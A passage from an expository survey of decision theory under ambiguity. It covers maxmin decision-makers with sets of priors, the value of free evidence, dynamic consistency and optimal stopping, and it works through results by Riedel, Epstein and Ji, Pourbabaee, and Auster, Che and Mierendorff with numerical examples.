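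Grünwald and Halpern prove that no rule for using the address has a better guarantee than the best single action for the overall disease rates. They assume that the doctor puts no probabilities on the possible relationships between address and disease, that the set of relationships considered contains every one consistent with the overall rates, and that the payoffs do not depend on the address. The second assumption is very strong, since a real doctor would usually know something about which neighbourhoods have more tuberculosis. When the set is smaller, they find that the right choice depends on what sort of adversary the doctor imagines playing against.

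They also show that adopting a convenient prior is not always an improvement. Suppose there are two neighbourhoods, 45 per cent of patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor starts with a uniform prior over the possible relationships between address and disease. After seeing one patient with tuberculosis from a neighbourhood, the doctor raises the probability that the next patient from there has it to 0.52, which is enough to change the diagnosis. If the address is irrelevant, the doctor is wrong about such patients 55 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent. The problem fades with more data. In the worst case, the Bayesian doctor then does almost as well as one who ignores the address, and in most other cases does much better.

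Bradley and Steele agree that something is wrong with paying to avoid free evidence, but they distinguish between rules that require it and rules that permit it. The maxmin rule requires it in the coin example. They prefer a rule that rejects an option only when another has a higher expected payoff under every prior. After the decision-maker sees the coin, this rule permits both betting and refusing, so the decision-maker can't predict which they will do. If q is 0.7, looking could be worth −0.17, 0, 0.1 or 0.27, depending on what the decision-maker chooses after each result. Paying a small fee not to look is worth slightly less than 0.1, which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than looking.

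Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence. For any prior in the set, the decision-maker might respond to each signal exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would, and by Good's theorem this is at least as good, by that prior, as not looking. So not looking is never certain to be better. This improves on maxmin only modestly, since in the coin example the rule would still permit paying up to 0.27 to avoid looking, although the bet is worth only 0.1. They think every plausible rule for sets of priors will sometimes permit such a payment.

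The philosopher Nilanjan Das argues that free evidence becomes unattractive when someone revises their beliefs by a rule that violates a weak reflection principle, which roughly requires present beliefs to fit the beliefs one expects to hold later. In the coin example, the decision-maker gives Z a probability of exactly ½ while knowing that it will soon be an interval. Das keeps sets of priors and still preserves the value of free evidence by adding a norm for how choices at different times should fit together. This moves him closer to the defenders of resolute choice, since a person can no longer judge each choice only by the beliefs they have when they make it.

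In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proposes that people with sets of priors value evidence, even if they sometimes avoid it, as long as they defer to their better-informed selves. A strict form of deference would require people to adopt any interval they expect to have later, so the decision-maker would have to give up the probability of ½ for Z before the toss. Molinari proposes two less demanding principles. Under the stronger one, people who learn that their informed self finds a gamble desirable must find it desirable too. Under the weaker one, they must only not want to sell the gamble. He proves that anyone who updates prior by prior satisfies both principles, even when dilation occurs.

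The result depends on Molinari's definition of "desirable", which requires a gamble to have a positive expected payoff under every prior. After seeing the coin, the informed self finds neither the bet nor the opposite side of it desirable, so the present self has no judgment to defer to. A maxmin decision-maker, however, firmly prefers to refuse at that point. Before the toss, handing the decision to this informed self is worth 0 and betting is worth 0.1, so the present self has good reason not to defer. Molinari accepts that supporters of maxmin may find his definition inadequate, but he thinks there are independent reasons to reject their rule.

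### When better evidence is still better

In some problems, the worst-case rule ranks experiments as Blackwell did, even without commitment. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* proves this for decision-makers who update prior by prior and choose the action with the best guarantee after each signal. The result holds under partially identified ambiguity, where the data can distinguish some groups of states from each other but never the states within a group.

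In one of its examples, a regulator decides whether to introduce a policy in one population after a study of another. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population lies within 1 of that figure, but the regulator has no idea where. Suppose the study indicates the right sign with probability r, and the regulator's payoff from approval is the effect in the target population. After a favourable study, the lowest expected effect is 1 × r − 3 × (1 − r) = 4r − 3. A favourable result occurs half the time, so a study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.1, and one right 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.3.

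The condition requires the decision-maker to have a single probability for each group of states. There can be a set of distributions within each group, as long as any distribution for one group can be combined with any for another. Evidence then changes only the probabilities of the groups. Each action has a fixed worst-case payoff within each group, so the decision-maker behaves like a Bayesian who is uncertain only about the group, and Blackwell's theorem applies.

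Links between the groups can undo this. Suppose the regulator also believes that the expected effect in the target population is exactly 0. A policy that the regulator will approve whatever the study finds is then worth 0 before the study. But the average of its guarantees after each result is −0.6 with an 80 per cent study and −0.8 with a 90 per cent study. The worst cases after favourable and unfavourable results now come from different priors. The coin example fails for the same reason, since q must be the same after heads as after tails.

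*Partially Identified Ambiguity* also proves that, when all the priors agree on how likely each signal is, the condition holds exactly when averaging the revised sets gives back the original set. It concludes that people should choose by the worst case after seeing the data only when the condition holds, because otherwise they are acting on beliefs they had ruled out. The paper does not cover the approval example, because the priors there disagree about the pass rate, putting it anywhere from 38 to 68 per cent. The 80 per cent test is useful in that example even without commitment, but only because the decision-maker still wants to follow the original plan after either result.

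## How long does a dynamically consistent maxmin decision-maker keep sampling?

So far the evidence has come all at once. Often it arrives gradually, gathering it takes time and money, and the decision-maker has to choose when to stop and act. A regulator, for instance, spends more money and delays its decision with each further month of a trial. Choosing when to stop is an optimal stopping problem, which a Bayesian solves by backward induction, working back from the last possible date. At each date, the Bayesian compares the payoff from acting now with the expected value of continuing for one more step, and acts as soon as continuing is no better.

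### When backward induction works

Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, gives an example in which this method fails for a maxmin decision-maker. A price moves twice, up or down each time. The decision-maker can take 2.5 at the start, or wait for one move and take 3 if it was up or 1 if it was down. Waiting until the end pays 6 if the two moves went in opposite directions and 0 otherwise. Each move is up with probability 1/3 under one of the two priors and 2/3 under the other.

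Two opposite moves have a probability of 4/9 under both priors, so a plan to wait until the end guarantees 2.67, which is better than 2.5. But after an up move, the worst prior is the one under which another up move is likely, so waiting is worth only 2 and the decision-maker takes the 3. Someone who foresees this values waiting at only 2.33 at the start and takes the 2.5.

Riedel avoids the conflict by requiring a rectangular set, one that is closed under recombining its one-step-ahead beliefs. In the example, this means adding priors such as one that gives the first up move a probability of 1/3 and a second up move a probability of 2/3. He proves that backward induction then works much as it does for a Bayesian. If Xₜ is the payoff from stopping at date t, the value of the problem is

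Uₜ = max{Xₜ, min over P of E_P[Uₜ₊₁ | evidence up to t]}

and it is optimal to stop as soon as Uₜ equals Xₜ. The same equation holds when there is no final date. In the published version, *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (2009), Riedel again uses a minimax theorem to connect this theory to the Bayesian one. In any given problem, the decision-maker stops when a Bayesian with one particular prior from the set would stop, though a different problem may call for a different prior.

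In one of Riedel's applications, a driver wants to park as close as possible to a pier and passes the spaces one at a time. Suppose each space is empty with a probability between 1 and 10 per cent. The worst prior is always the one with 1 per cent, so the driver starts accepting empty spaces 68 places before the pier. A driver who was sure the probability was 10 per cent would wait until 6 places before the pier.

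The driver in this example learns nothing from the spaces already passed, so the probability for the next one always lies between 1 and 10 per cent. A theory of sampling needs an interval that changes with the evidence.

### Learning about an urn

Epstein and Ji (2019) build such a theory in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, using another of Ellsberg's examples, which has two urns. The known urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls. In the unknown urn, the proportion of red is ½ + θ, where θ is either α or −α. The person knows the size of this bias but not its direction.

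The decision-maker can bet on red from the unknown urn, on blue from the unknown urn, or on the known urn. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. A bet on the known urn is therefore worth ½ and serves as the default action. A bet on the unknown urn is worth ½ + α if the urn leans towards the chosen colour and ½ − α if it leans the other way.

Before betting, the person can watch a signal

Zₜ = θt + σBₜ

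at a cost of c per unit of time. Here Bₜ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose value at time t has mean 0 and variance t. The signal drifts up if the urn leans towards red and down if it leans towards blue, and σ is the amount of noise.

At the start, the probability that the urn leans towards red lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures the ambiguity. When ε = 0, the person is a Bayesian with even odds. When ε > 0, either bet on the unknown urn guarantees only ½ − εα, so the known urn is the best choice without evidence.

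Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a red lean by exp(2αZₜ/σ²). Applying it to both ends of the interval gives a new interval at each moment. Epstein and Ji use this interval only for beliefs about the next instant, and their rectangular set contains every way of stringing such beliefs together. The person then chooses a stopping time τ to solve

max over τ of (min over P of E_P[X_τ − cτ])

where X_τ is the guarantee of the best bet once sampling stops.

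When the evidence favours red, the worst belief about the next instant is the one that gives a red lean the lowest probability, because it makes further confirmation least likely. When the evidence favours blue, the worst belief is at the other end of the interval, so it changes each time the signal crosses zero.

### The cutoff

The solution uses the function

l(r) = 2 log(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r)

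which is 0 at r = ½ and grows without limit as r approaches 1. Let r̂ be the number for which l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²). Epstein and Ji prove that the person refuses to sample at all, and bets on the known urn, exactly when ε is at least 2r̂ − 1. This cutoff is higher when the bias is larger, the signal is clearer or sampling is cheaper. It is always above 0, so a Bayesian with even odds samples at least a little whatever the cost.

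Below the cutoff, the person samples until the signal reaches one of two boundaries, z̄ or −z̄, and then bets on red or blue accordingly. The boundary is

z̄ = (σ²/2α) [log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) + log(r̄/(1 − r̄))]

where r̄ solves l(r̄) + l((1 + ε)/2) = 4α³/(cσ²). The number r̄ is the lowest probability of a red lean, over the updated interval, at the moment when the person stops and bets on red.

Epstein and Ji's numerical example has α = 1/8, σ = 1 and c = 0.01. The cutoff is only 0.0488, so an initial interval from 0.475 to 0.525 is enough to make the person refuse. If the sampling cost is ten times lower, with c = 0.001, then 2α³/(cσ²) is about 3.91, r̂ is 0.713 and the cutoff rises to 0.426.

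| ε | Initial probability of a red lean | Boundary z̄ | Average sampling time | Chance of the right bet | Gain in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.32 | 33.3 | 83% | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.94 | 38.8 | 85% | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7.28 | 42.0 | 86% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | none | 0 | no bet on this urn | 0 |

More ambiguity makes the person sample for longer, until the cutoff, where sampling time drops from 42 to zero. Epstein and Ji explain this by two effects. Greater ambiguity makes the signal less informative in the worst case, so learning takes longer. It also lowers the worst-case value of betting on the unknown urn, so weak evidence can no longer change the choice. Only long samples are then useful, and eventually even those aren't worth taking. In the example with c = 0.01, the average sampling time rises by only about 0.5% before the cutoff.

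Someone who starts sampling never goes back to the known urn. They are certain that the unknown urn is biased one way or the other, so a signal near zero after a long time can only be noise, and they are in the same situation as when they started. Epstein and Ji expect this to change if the person also thinks the urn might be evenly balanced.

### What the refusal depends on

This refusal to sample requires a safe option. Without the known urn, the person faces the classical problem of testing two hypotheses against each other, which Epstein and Ji also solve. If the two hypotheses look equally good at the start, the person always samples for a while.

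Even with the known urn available, equal prospects for red and blue are the least favourable starting point for learning. In the last row of the table, a person who had already seen a signal of 1, for example, would keep sampling, because a little more evidence could show whether red is a better bet than the known urn.

The maxmin decision-maker can also refuse to sample when every Bayesian with a prior in the initial interval would sample. *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns* (Epstein and Ji, 2017), an earlier version of the work, compares the maxmin decision-maker with two Bayesians who hold the most extreme priors. With c = 0.001, both Bayesians sample when ε is below 0.66, but the maxmin decision-maker refuses once ε reaches 0.426. Each Bayesian keeps one prior, while the maxmin decision-maker switches between the two whenever the evidence changes direction. How much each Bayesian would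 sample is therefore a poor guide to how much a maxmin decision-maker will sample.

The approval example differs because only approval has an uncertain payoff. Epstein and Ji note that when a person can bet on only one colour from the unknown urn, the worst prior is always the one that gives that colour the lowest probability. Likewise, a decision-maker who puts the probability that the product is good between 0.3 and 0.8 samples exactly like a Bayesian whose prior is 0.3.

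Suppose the signal drifts up at a rate of ½ for a good product and down at the same rate for a bad one, with σ = 1 and a cost of 0.05 per unit of time. The decision-maker approves once the lowest probability that the product is good reaches 0.865, and refuses once it falls to 0.135. They would refuse at once if sampling cost more than 0.139, or if the original interval started at 0.1 instead of 0.3. Raising the upper end of the interval makes no difference.

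### Trying an ambiguous option

In these models the person finishes learning before choosing, but a doctor with a new treatment learns about it by giving it to patients who could have had the established one. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies this kind of choice. A known option yields r per unit of time. A new option yields either a low rate L or a high rate H, plus noise, and the decision-maker learns about it only by using it.

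The decision-maker has a single probability p that the new option is the good one. The ambiguity is about the noise, which might push results up or down. Pourbabaee uses variational preferences, which are related to maxmin. A parameter k sets the penalty for moving away from a benchmark distribution, and a smaller k means more ambiguity aversion. *Multiple-prior valuation of cash flows subject to capital requirements* (2021) notes that Engelage extended Riedel's stopping theory to variational preferences.

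In the worst case, the noise lowers the payoff of the new option by a constant σ²δ/(2k), where δ is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. The decision-maker uses the new option as long as p is above the threshold

p̄ = (λ − 1)η/(λ − η)

with

η = (r − L)/(H − L) + σ²δ/(2k(H − L))

λ = ½ + ½√(1 + 8δσ²/(H − L)²)

The number η is the probability at which the new option would break even for someone who ignored what they could learn from it. The threshold is lower than η because using the option also provides information. Ambiguity aversion raises η and therefore the threshold, so the decision-maker needs more confidence to start exploring and gives up sooner.

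Pourbabaee also adds an expert who reports continuously on the new option, with noise that is not ambiguous. For his illustrations he sets r = 0.2, L = 0, H = 1, δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.4, with a noise level of 0.3 for the expert. His formulas then give these thresholds:

| | Without the expert | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity aversion | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity aversion (k = 0.14) | 0.32 | 0.64 |

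The expert raises the threshold because the decision-maker can now wait for good news while collecting the known payoff. This reason does not depend on ambiguity, and the threshold also rises for someone who is not averse to it. Pourbabaee finds that the expert is most valuable at intermediate beliefs, where the decision-maker would otherwise use the new option without much confidence in it.

Unlike in the urn model, more ambiguity aversion never leads to longer exploration here. The decision-maker faces the worst-case loss for as long as they use the new option, and no amount of evidence reduces it.

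### Does the enlarged set contain beliefs nobody held?

The main objection to rectangular sets, that they add beliefs the decision-maker never held, applies to the urn model as it did to the coin example. The urn's composition is fixed, but the worst case in the rectangular set has the signal behave as if the urn leaned as far as possible towards blue whenever the evidence favours red, and towards red whenever it favours blue. No prior in the original interval implies this pattern.

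We can use the table to measure how much these extra beliefs matter. With c = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, Epstein and Ji's decision-maker refuses to sample and gets 0.5. Suppose the person instead follows the plan in the first row, sampling until the signal reaches 6.32 or −6.32 and then betting on the colour it favours. Because the plan treats the colours alike, it has an 83 per cent chance of leading to the right bet and takes 33.3 units of time on average, whichever way the urn is biased. Its expected payoff after sampling costs is therefore 0.549 under every prior in the original interval.

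No other plan guarantees more over that interval, because the interval includes even odds, and a Bayesian with even odds can expect at most 0.549. The argument applies for any ε, so a maxmin decision-maker who kept the original set of priors and could commit to a plan would sample exactly like this Bayesian, however ambiguous the urn was. Both the refusal to sample and the longer sampling below the cutoff come entirely from the beliefs that rectangularity adds.

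Epstein and Ji acknowledge that the larger set pastes together "alien posteriors", meaning updated beliefs that come from different priors. They reply, citing Epstein and Schneider's 2003 paper, that the set represents both the probability laws the person considers possible and the person's reasoning by backward induction. On this reading, the person doesn't have to believe that the urn changes its lean. The extra beliefs reflect that the person will judge by the worst case again at every later moment, and that the worst case will have changed by then.

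Epstein and Ji also defend consistency as a standard for good advice. They argue that it makes little sense to recommend a criterion that leads people to make plans they will want to abandon, and then to have them outmanoeuvre their future selves. Some statisticians object that surprises are inevitable, so no plan should bind a person for ever. Epstein and Ji agree that people should reconsider after a real surprise, but they know of no convincing model of how to prepare for one.

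The reply is reasonable for someone who will decide afresh at every moment and wants to avoid conflict with their later choices. But 0.5 is still not the best guarantee available under the person's original beliefs, and the reply gives someone who can commit to a sampling plan no reason to refuse evidence. The dispute makes no difference in the approval example, because the lowest prior remains the worst one throughout, so the original and enlarged sets lead to the same plan.

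## What happens when the worst case changes during sampling?

In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024) keep the original set of priors rather than enlarging it to make plans consistent. Their decision-maker updates the set prior by prior and knows that later judgements may conflict with present ones. The decision-maker can search for evidence much longer than first intended, and may stop early to avoid doing so.

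### Searching for proof

Suppose a product is either good (state R) or bad (state L), and a decision-maker can irreversibly approve it (action r) or refuse it (action ℓ). At any moment the decision-maker can act or keep searching, which costs c per unit of time. If the product is good, conclusive proof arrives at random at rate λ, so the chance of finding it in a short period dt is λdt. If the product is bad, no proof ever arrives. Auster and colleagues give the examples of a biotech chief executive trying to show that a drug works and a theorist trying to prove a theorem.

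Once proof arrives, the decision-maker approves. Until then, they grow less confident. A good product produces no proof in the period dt with probability 1 − λdt, and a bad one with probability 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the product is good by 1 − λdt. The odds therefore shrink at the rate λ, and the probability p that the product is good changes according to

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

Let A be the loss from refusing a good product instead of approving it, and B the loss from approving a bad product instead of refusing it. For a Bayesian who is about to refuse, searching a moment longer costs c dt and finds proof with probability λp dt, and the proof is worth A. The Bayesian therefore refuses once p has fallen to

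q = c/(λA)

There is also a higher threshold, above which a Bayesian approves without searching. Between the two thresholds, the Bayesian searches. As c rises the thresholds move together, and they meet at the belief B/(A + B), where approval and refusal are equally good. This happens when the cost reaches

c̄ = λAB/(A + B)

At this cost or above, nobody searches, whether they are Bayesian or maxmin.

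In the example for this section, λ = 1, c = 0.1, and the decision-maker gets 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Then A = B = 1, q = 0.1 and c̄ = 0.5. A Bayesian searches at any belief between 0.1 and about 0.84. Someone who starts at p and finds nothing gives up after ln(9p/(1 − p)) units of time, and their expected payoff at the start is

V(p) = 0.9 − 0.1(1 − p) ln(9p/(1 − p))

This is lowest at p = 0.476, where it equals 0.790.

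In the earlier approval example, the lowest prior was always the worst case. Here, refusing a good product is a mistake, so someone about to refuse has to worry that the product is good.

### Measuring the ambiguity

Suppose the decision-maker's beliefs run from a lowest probability l to a highest probability h. Auster and colleagues define the degree of ambiguity as the width of this interval in log-odds:

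Δ = ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(l/(1 − l))

While no proof arrives, the odds under every prior shrink by the same factor, e^(−λt). The logarithms of the highest and lowest odds therefore both fall by λt, and the difference between them, Δ, stays constant. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the odds run from 1.5 to 4 and Δ = ln(4/1.5) = 0.98. After 2.60 units of time without proof, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.23. The probability interval is narrower, but Δ is still 0.98. Only proof can settle the disagreement between the priors, because unsuccessful search lowers the whole interval without reducing Δ.

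### A plan that later selves abandon

Consider a plan to search for T units of time and then refuse if no proof has arrived. If the product is good, proof arrives in time with probability 1 − e^(−T), and the average search also lasts 1 − e^(−T). The plan's expected payoff is therefore

0.9(1 − e^(−T)) if the product is good

1 − 0.1T if the product is bad

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the decision-maker can commit to a plan. By the minimax theorem, the best payoff they can guarantee is the lowest Bayesian payoff over the interval, which is 0.796 at p = 0.6. The best plan is to search as a Bayesian with p = 0.6 would, for ln(13.5) = 2.60 units of time.

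By then, the lowest belief has fallen to 0.10, and a Bayesian who held it would stop. But the highest belief is still 0.23, and at that belief refusal looks risky.

| Choice at time 2.60 | Payoff at belief 0.10 | Payoff at belief 0.23 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Search for another 0.98, then refuse | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Without commitment, the decision-maker keeps searching until the highest belief has also fallen to 0.1, which takes ln(36) = 3.58 units of time in total.

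The conflict arises because the decision-maker fears both searching at length for proof that doesn't exist and refusing a good product. When a lot of searching remains, the plan does worse if the product is bad, so the worst case is the lowest probability that the product is good. When little searching remains, the plan does worse if the product is good, because proof may not arrive in time, and the worst case becomes the highest probability. The two payoffs above are equal at T = 2.10. The original plan has 2.10 units of searching left at time 0.50, so its worst case changes then, long before the planned stopping time.

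Someone who can predict the longer search values it at 0.782 at the start, compared with 0.796 for the original plan. Being unable to commit to the original plan therefore lowers the value by only 0.014 here, but the loss is larger with a wider interval.

### A game between successive selves

Auster and colleagues treat the decision-maker at each moment as a separate player who takes as given what later selves will do. Since Δ is constant, the highest belief h determines the whole interval, so each self's choice can depend on h alone. A strategy specifies the probability m of stopping outright, the rate ν of stopping at random, and the probability ρ of approving after stopping.

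Let V(b, h) be the strategy's expected payoff at a belief b in the interval when the highest belief is h. Let π(h) be the worst belief, and let U(b) be the payoff at b from stopping and approving with probability ρ.

It would be natural to require only that no self gains by deviating from the strategy. But then stopping at once, at every belief, would count as an equilibrium. A self who kept searching would do so only for an instant before the next self stopped, and an instant of searching almost never finds proof. To exclude such cases, Auster and colleagues suppose that each self controls the decision for a short period, and then let the length of this period shrink to zero. The result is a set of conditions on the function

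G = m[U(b) − V] + (1 − m){−c + ν[U(b) − V] + λb[u(r, R) − V] − λb(1 − b) ∂V/∂b − λh(1 − h) ∂V/∂h}

where u(r, R) is the payoff from approving a good product. The term in m is the gain from stopping outright. The braces contain the cost of searching, the gain from stopping at random, the gain from finding proof, and two terms for the fall in beliefs when no proof arrives. A Bayesian's equation has only one such term, because a single belief both determines what later selves will do and serves to evaluate it. Here h determines their behaviour, while the current self evaluates it at b.

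An equilibrium has to satisfy three conditions for every h:

- G = 0 at the chosen strategy and the worst belief, so V correctly values the strategy.
- The chosen m, ν and ρ maximise G when b = π(h).
- The belief π(h) minimises G over the interval, given the chosen m, ν and ρ.

The solution is a saddle point, a maximum over the current self's choices and a minimum over beliefs. The belief π(h) must also minimise V over the interval, and stopping immediately must not be better than V at that belief. These conditions express consistent planning in continuous time, with each self making the best choice for the immediate future, which is all it controls.

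### Why would someone stop at random?

We can find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last possible stopping time. When the highest belief is between 0.1 and 0.476, it is also the worst one, and the decision-maker searches as a Bayesian with that belief would. When the highest belief is slightly above 0.476, more than 2.10 units of searching remain, so the lowest belief becomes the worst one. The decision-maker may then want to refuse at once, depending on how low that belief is.

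With an initial interval from 0.6 to 0.8, the lowest belief is 0.25 when the highest is 0.476. Refusing is worth 0.75 at the lowest belief, less than the 0.790 from searching, so the decision-maker never stops early and searches for 3.58 units of time.

Suppose the initial interval runs from 0.3 to 0.8, as in the approval example, so that Δ = 2.23. When the highest belief reaches 0.476, the lowest is 0.09. At the lowest belief, refusing is worth 0.91, much better than searching. But if the decision-maker were certain to refuse, the worst belief would be the highest one, where refusing is worth 0.52 and searching looks better. So each choice is worse than the other at its own worst-case belief.

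Randomising solves this problem. The decision-maker keeps searching but may refuse at any moment, at a rate that makes the expected payoff the same whether the product is good or bad. Let W(h) be this common payoff. Searching helps if the product is good, because proof arrives at the rate λ and raises the payoff from W to 1. Random refusals help if the product is bad, because refusing then pays 1 instead of 0. The two effects balance when

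ν = λ(1 − W)

Every belief in the interval now gives the same payoff, so any of them can serve as the worst case. The decision-maker is willing to randomise if the worst belief is 1 − W, where refusing is worth exactly W. The payoff itself follows from

h(1 − h) dW/dh = (1 − W)² − c/λ

starting from W = 0.790 at h = 0.476. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.8, the solution is as follows.

| Time without proof | Interval at the start of the period | Behaviour |
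|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.80 | Search |
| 0.17 to 1.48 | 0.27 to 0.77 | Search, with random refusals at a rate falling from 0.27 to 0.21 |
| 1.48 to 3.58 | 0.09 to 0.48 | Search |
| 3.58 | 0.01 to 0.10 | Refuse |

If no proof arrives, the decision-maker has a 27 per cent chance of refusing before time 1.48. One who has not refused by then will search until 3.58. The early refusals protect the decision-maker from a long search that, at the lowest belief, is very likely to fail. An observer might think them rash, because the middle of the interval is still close to even odds when they happen.

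Random stopping guarantees 0.731 at the start, while always searching until 3.58 would guarantee 0.712. If the decision-maker could commit, searching for 2.10 units of time and then refusing would guarantee 0.790. Random stopping therefore recovers only about a quarter of what the decision-maker loses by being unable to commit.

### How much ambiguity produces each pattern?

The pattern depends on both Δ and the cost of searching. Besides c̄, there is a lower critical cost

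c̲ = c̄ × D(r)/(D(r) + D(ℓ))

where D(r) is the difference between approval's payoffs in the two states, and D(ℓ) is the difference between refusal's. In the example, c̲ = 0.25. If the whole interval is close enough to 0 or 1, the decision-maker acts without searching. Otherwise the patterns are these:

| Cost of searching | Degree of ambiguity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| c̄ or more | Any | No search |
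| Below c̄ | Small | Search until the highest belief reaches q |
| Below c̄ | Large | Random refusals at intermediate beliefs, then search until the highest belief reaches q |
| Between c̲ and c̄ | Above a further limit that depends on c | As in the previous row, except that some intervals with higher upper ends lead to an immediate random choice between approval and refusal |

Random refusals begin when, at the moment the worst case changes, refusing at the lowest belief becomes better than searching. In the example, this requires Δ to be above 1.23. More ambiguity is required when the search cost c is lower, with Δ having to exceed 1.51 if c = 0.05 and 2.31 if c = 0.01. A long search does less harm when c is low, so there is less reason to prevent it.

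Auster and colleagues also find that if immediate approval is attractive enough, the decision-maker approves outright, with some probability, when the highest belief passes the Bayesian approval threshold. In the example, this happens if the cost is between about 0.24 and 0.5.

The equilibrium is unique when c is below c̲ or at least c̄. For costs in between, other equilibria exist in which the decision-maker stops searching at more beliefs because they expect their later selves to stop too. Auster and colleagues set these equilibria aside because every self prefers the main one and would choose it if the selves could coordinate.

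Under complete ambiguity, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and unsuccessful search leaves it unchanged, so the decision-maker faces the same problem at every moment. If c is below c̲, they search and refuse at random at a constant rate. In the example, the rate is 0.316 and the guarantee is 0.684, compared with 0.5 from tossing a coin between approval and refusal. If c is 0.25 or more, they toss the coin at once. Complete ambiguity therefore doesn't prevent search when c is below c̲. In Epstein and Ji's model, by contrast, the bettor has a safe alternative and refuses to sample once ambiguity is large enough.

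### Does ambiguity lengthen the search?

Auster and colleagues compare decision-makers whose intervals are centred, in log-odds, on the true probability θ that the product is good. More ambiguity lengthens the average search when θ is low and shortens it when θ is higher. The numerical example ranges from a Bayesian whose prior is θ to a decision-maker whose interval runs from 0 to 1.

| True probability that the product is good | Average search, accurate Bayesian | Average search, complete ambiguity |
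|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.24 |

The Bayesian knows when a search is unlikely to succeed and gives up sooner, whereas the decision-maker with complete ambiguity behaves the same way whatever θ is. This decision-maker spends an average of 3.16 units of time on a bad product and 0.76 on a good one, and so searches longest on average when the product is most likely to be bad.

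Ambiguity also spreads out the stopping times. Auster and colleagues prove that, if c is at most c̲, someone with a larger set of priors is more likely to have stopped by any early date and less likely to have stopped by any late one. They exclude the case in which the decision-maker approves outright at the approval threshold. For example, extending the interval from 0.6–0.8 to 0.3–0.8 adds the chance of an early refusal without changing the last stopping time, while raising the upper end delays it.

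Someone who continues after many failures may seem to be committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is to continue with a project because of what one has already spent on it. In the model, the decision-maker ignores past spending and continues because, at the highest belief, the product could still be good enough to justify more searching. Auster and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion could therefore explain some apparent cases of the fallacy. They also cite a 2016 survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox, in which indecisive people tended to be more impulsive. This fits the model, but Barkley-Levenson and Fox suggest that both traits come from a wish to avoid the unpleasantness of deciding.

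### Evidence for either state

So far, the decision-maker could only look for proof that the product is good. Auster and colleagues also consider someone who can divide their attention between looking for proof that it is good and looking for proof that it is bad. If they spend a share α of their attention on the first search, it produces proof at rate αλ if the product is good, and the second search produces proof at rate (1 − α)λ if the product is bad.

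With the payoffs in our example, the result depends on whether c is below λ/(1 + e²), which is about 0.119. If it is, as when c = 0.1, a Bayesian with even odds divides their attention equally and searches until they know the truth. Proof arrives at a rate of ½ in either state, so the search lasts 2 units of time on average and the expected payoff is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A maxmin decision-maker whose interval includes even odds does the same, and their interval never moves because finding nothing favours neither state.

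For the interval from 0.3 to 0.8, the second source therefore raises the guarantee from 0.731 to 0.8. No plan can guarantee more, because 0.8 is the most a Bayesian with even odds can expect. The conflict between selves also disappears, because the worst belief stays at ½ and no self has a reason to change the plan. However, someone with a wide interval now searches until they find proof, even when an observer with good reason to think the product is bad would have stopped.

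When c is between 0.119 and 0.5, random stopping occurs again if ambiguity is large. If the interval is very wide, the decision-maker may divide their attention equally as a hedge, although no Bayesian would do so at this cost, whatever their prior.

### Gradual evidence

In another extension, evidence arrives as a noisy, drifting signal like the one in the urn model, and the payoffs are again symmetric. If ambiguity is small, the decision-maker refuses when the highest belief falls to a lower boundary and approves when the lowest belief rises to an upper boundary.

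These boundaries are closer to ½ than a Bayesian's. Someone close to refusing finds it less attractive to continue because they know that new evidence might move them towards approval, where their later selves would search for too long. Near the boundaries, the decision-maker still tends to search more than their earlier selves would want.

With large ambiguity and cheap signals, random stopping occurs near the middle of the range. The decision-maker sometimes approves when the evidence slightly favours a bad product, and sometimes refuses when it slightly favours a good one. Auster and colleagues explain this as a hedge. If the product is in fact good, someone whose evidence has started to point towards refusal will need a long time to reach approval, and an occasional immediate approval compensates for this. The same logic applies in the search for proof, but a procedure for approving products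 that worked this way would be hard to defend.

### How far do the results depend on updating?

Prior-by-prior updating keeps even the priors that made the evidence unlikely. At the opposite extreme, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that made it most likely. When a search finds nothing, that is always the prior that gives a good product the lowest probability. Auster and colleagues note that the decision-maker would therefore discard every other prior after the first instant.

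In the example with priors from 0.6 to 0.8, maximum-likelihood updating would leave only 0.6, and the decision-maker would stop at 2.60, as first planned. With priors from 0.3 to 0.8, it would leave only 0.3, and they would refuse after 1.35 units of time. Over the original interval of priors, refusing then guarantees only 0.706, less than the 0.731 from prior-by-prior updating with random stopping. So maximum-likelihood updating always prevents the prolonged search, but it can make the decision-maker give up too soon. Auster and colleagues leave open what happens under milder rules, which discard only the priors that fit the evidence badly.

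Making the set of priors rectangular removes the conflict, but the search remains long. With priors from 0.6 to 0.8, the enlarged set includes beliefs under which proof arrives as slowly as at the lowest prior and a final refusal is as risky as at the highest. Under backward induction, the decision-maker then searches for about 3.51 units of time, almost as long as before, as planned from the start. They no longer stop at random, because no self has any reason to restrain a later one.

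### How far do they depend on foresight and randomisation?

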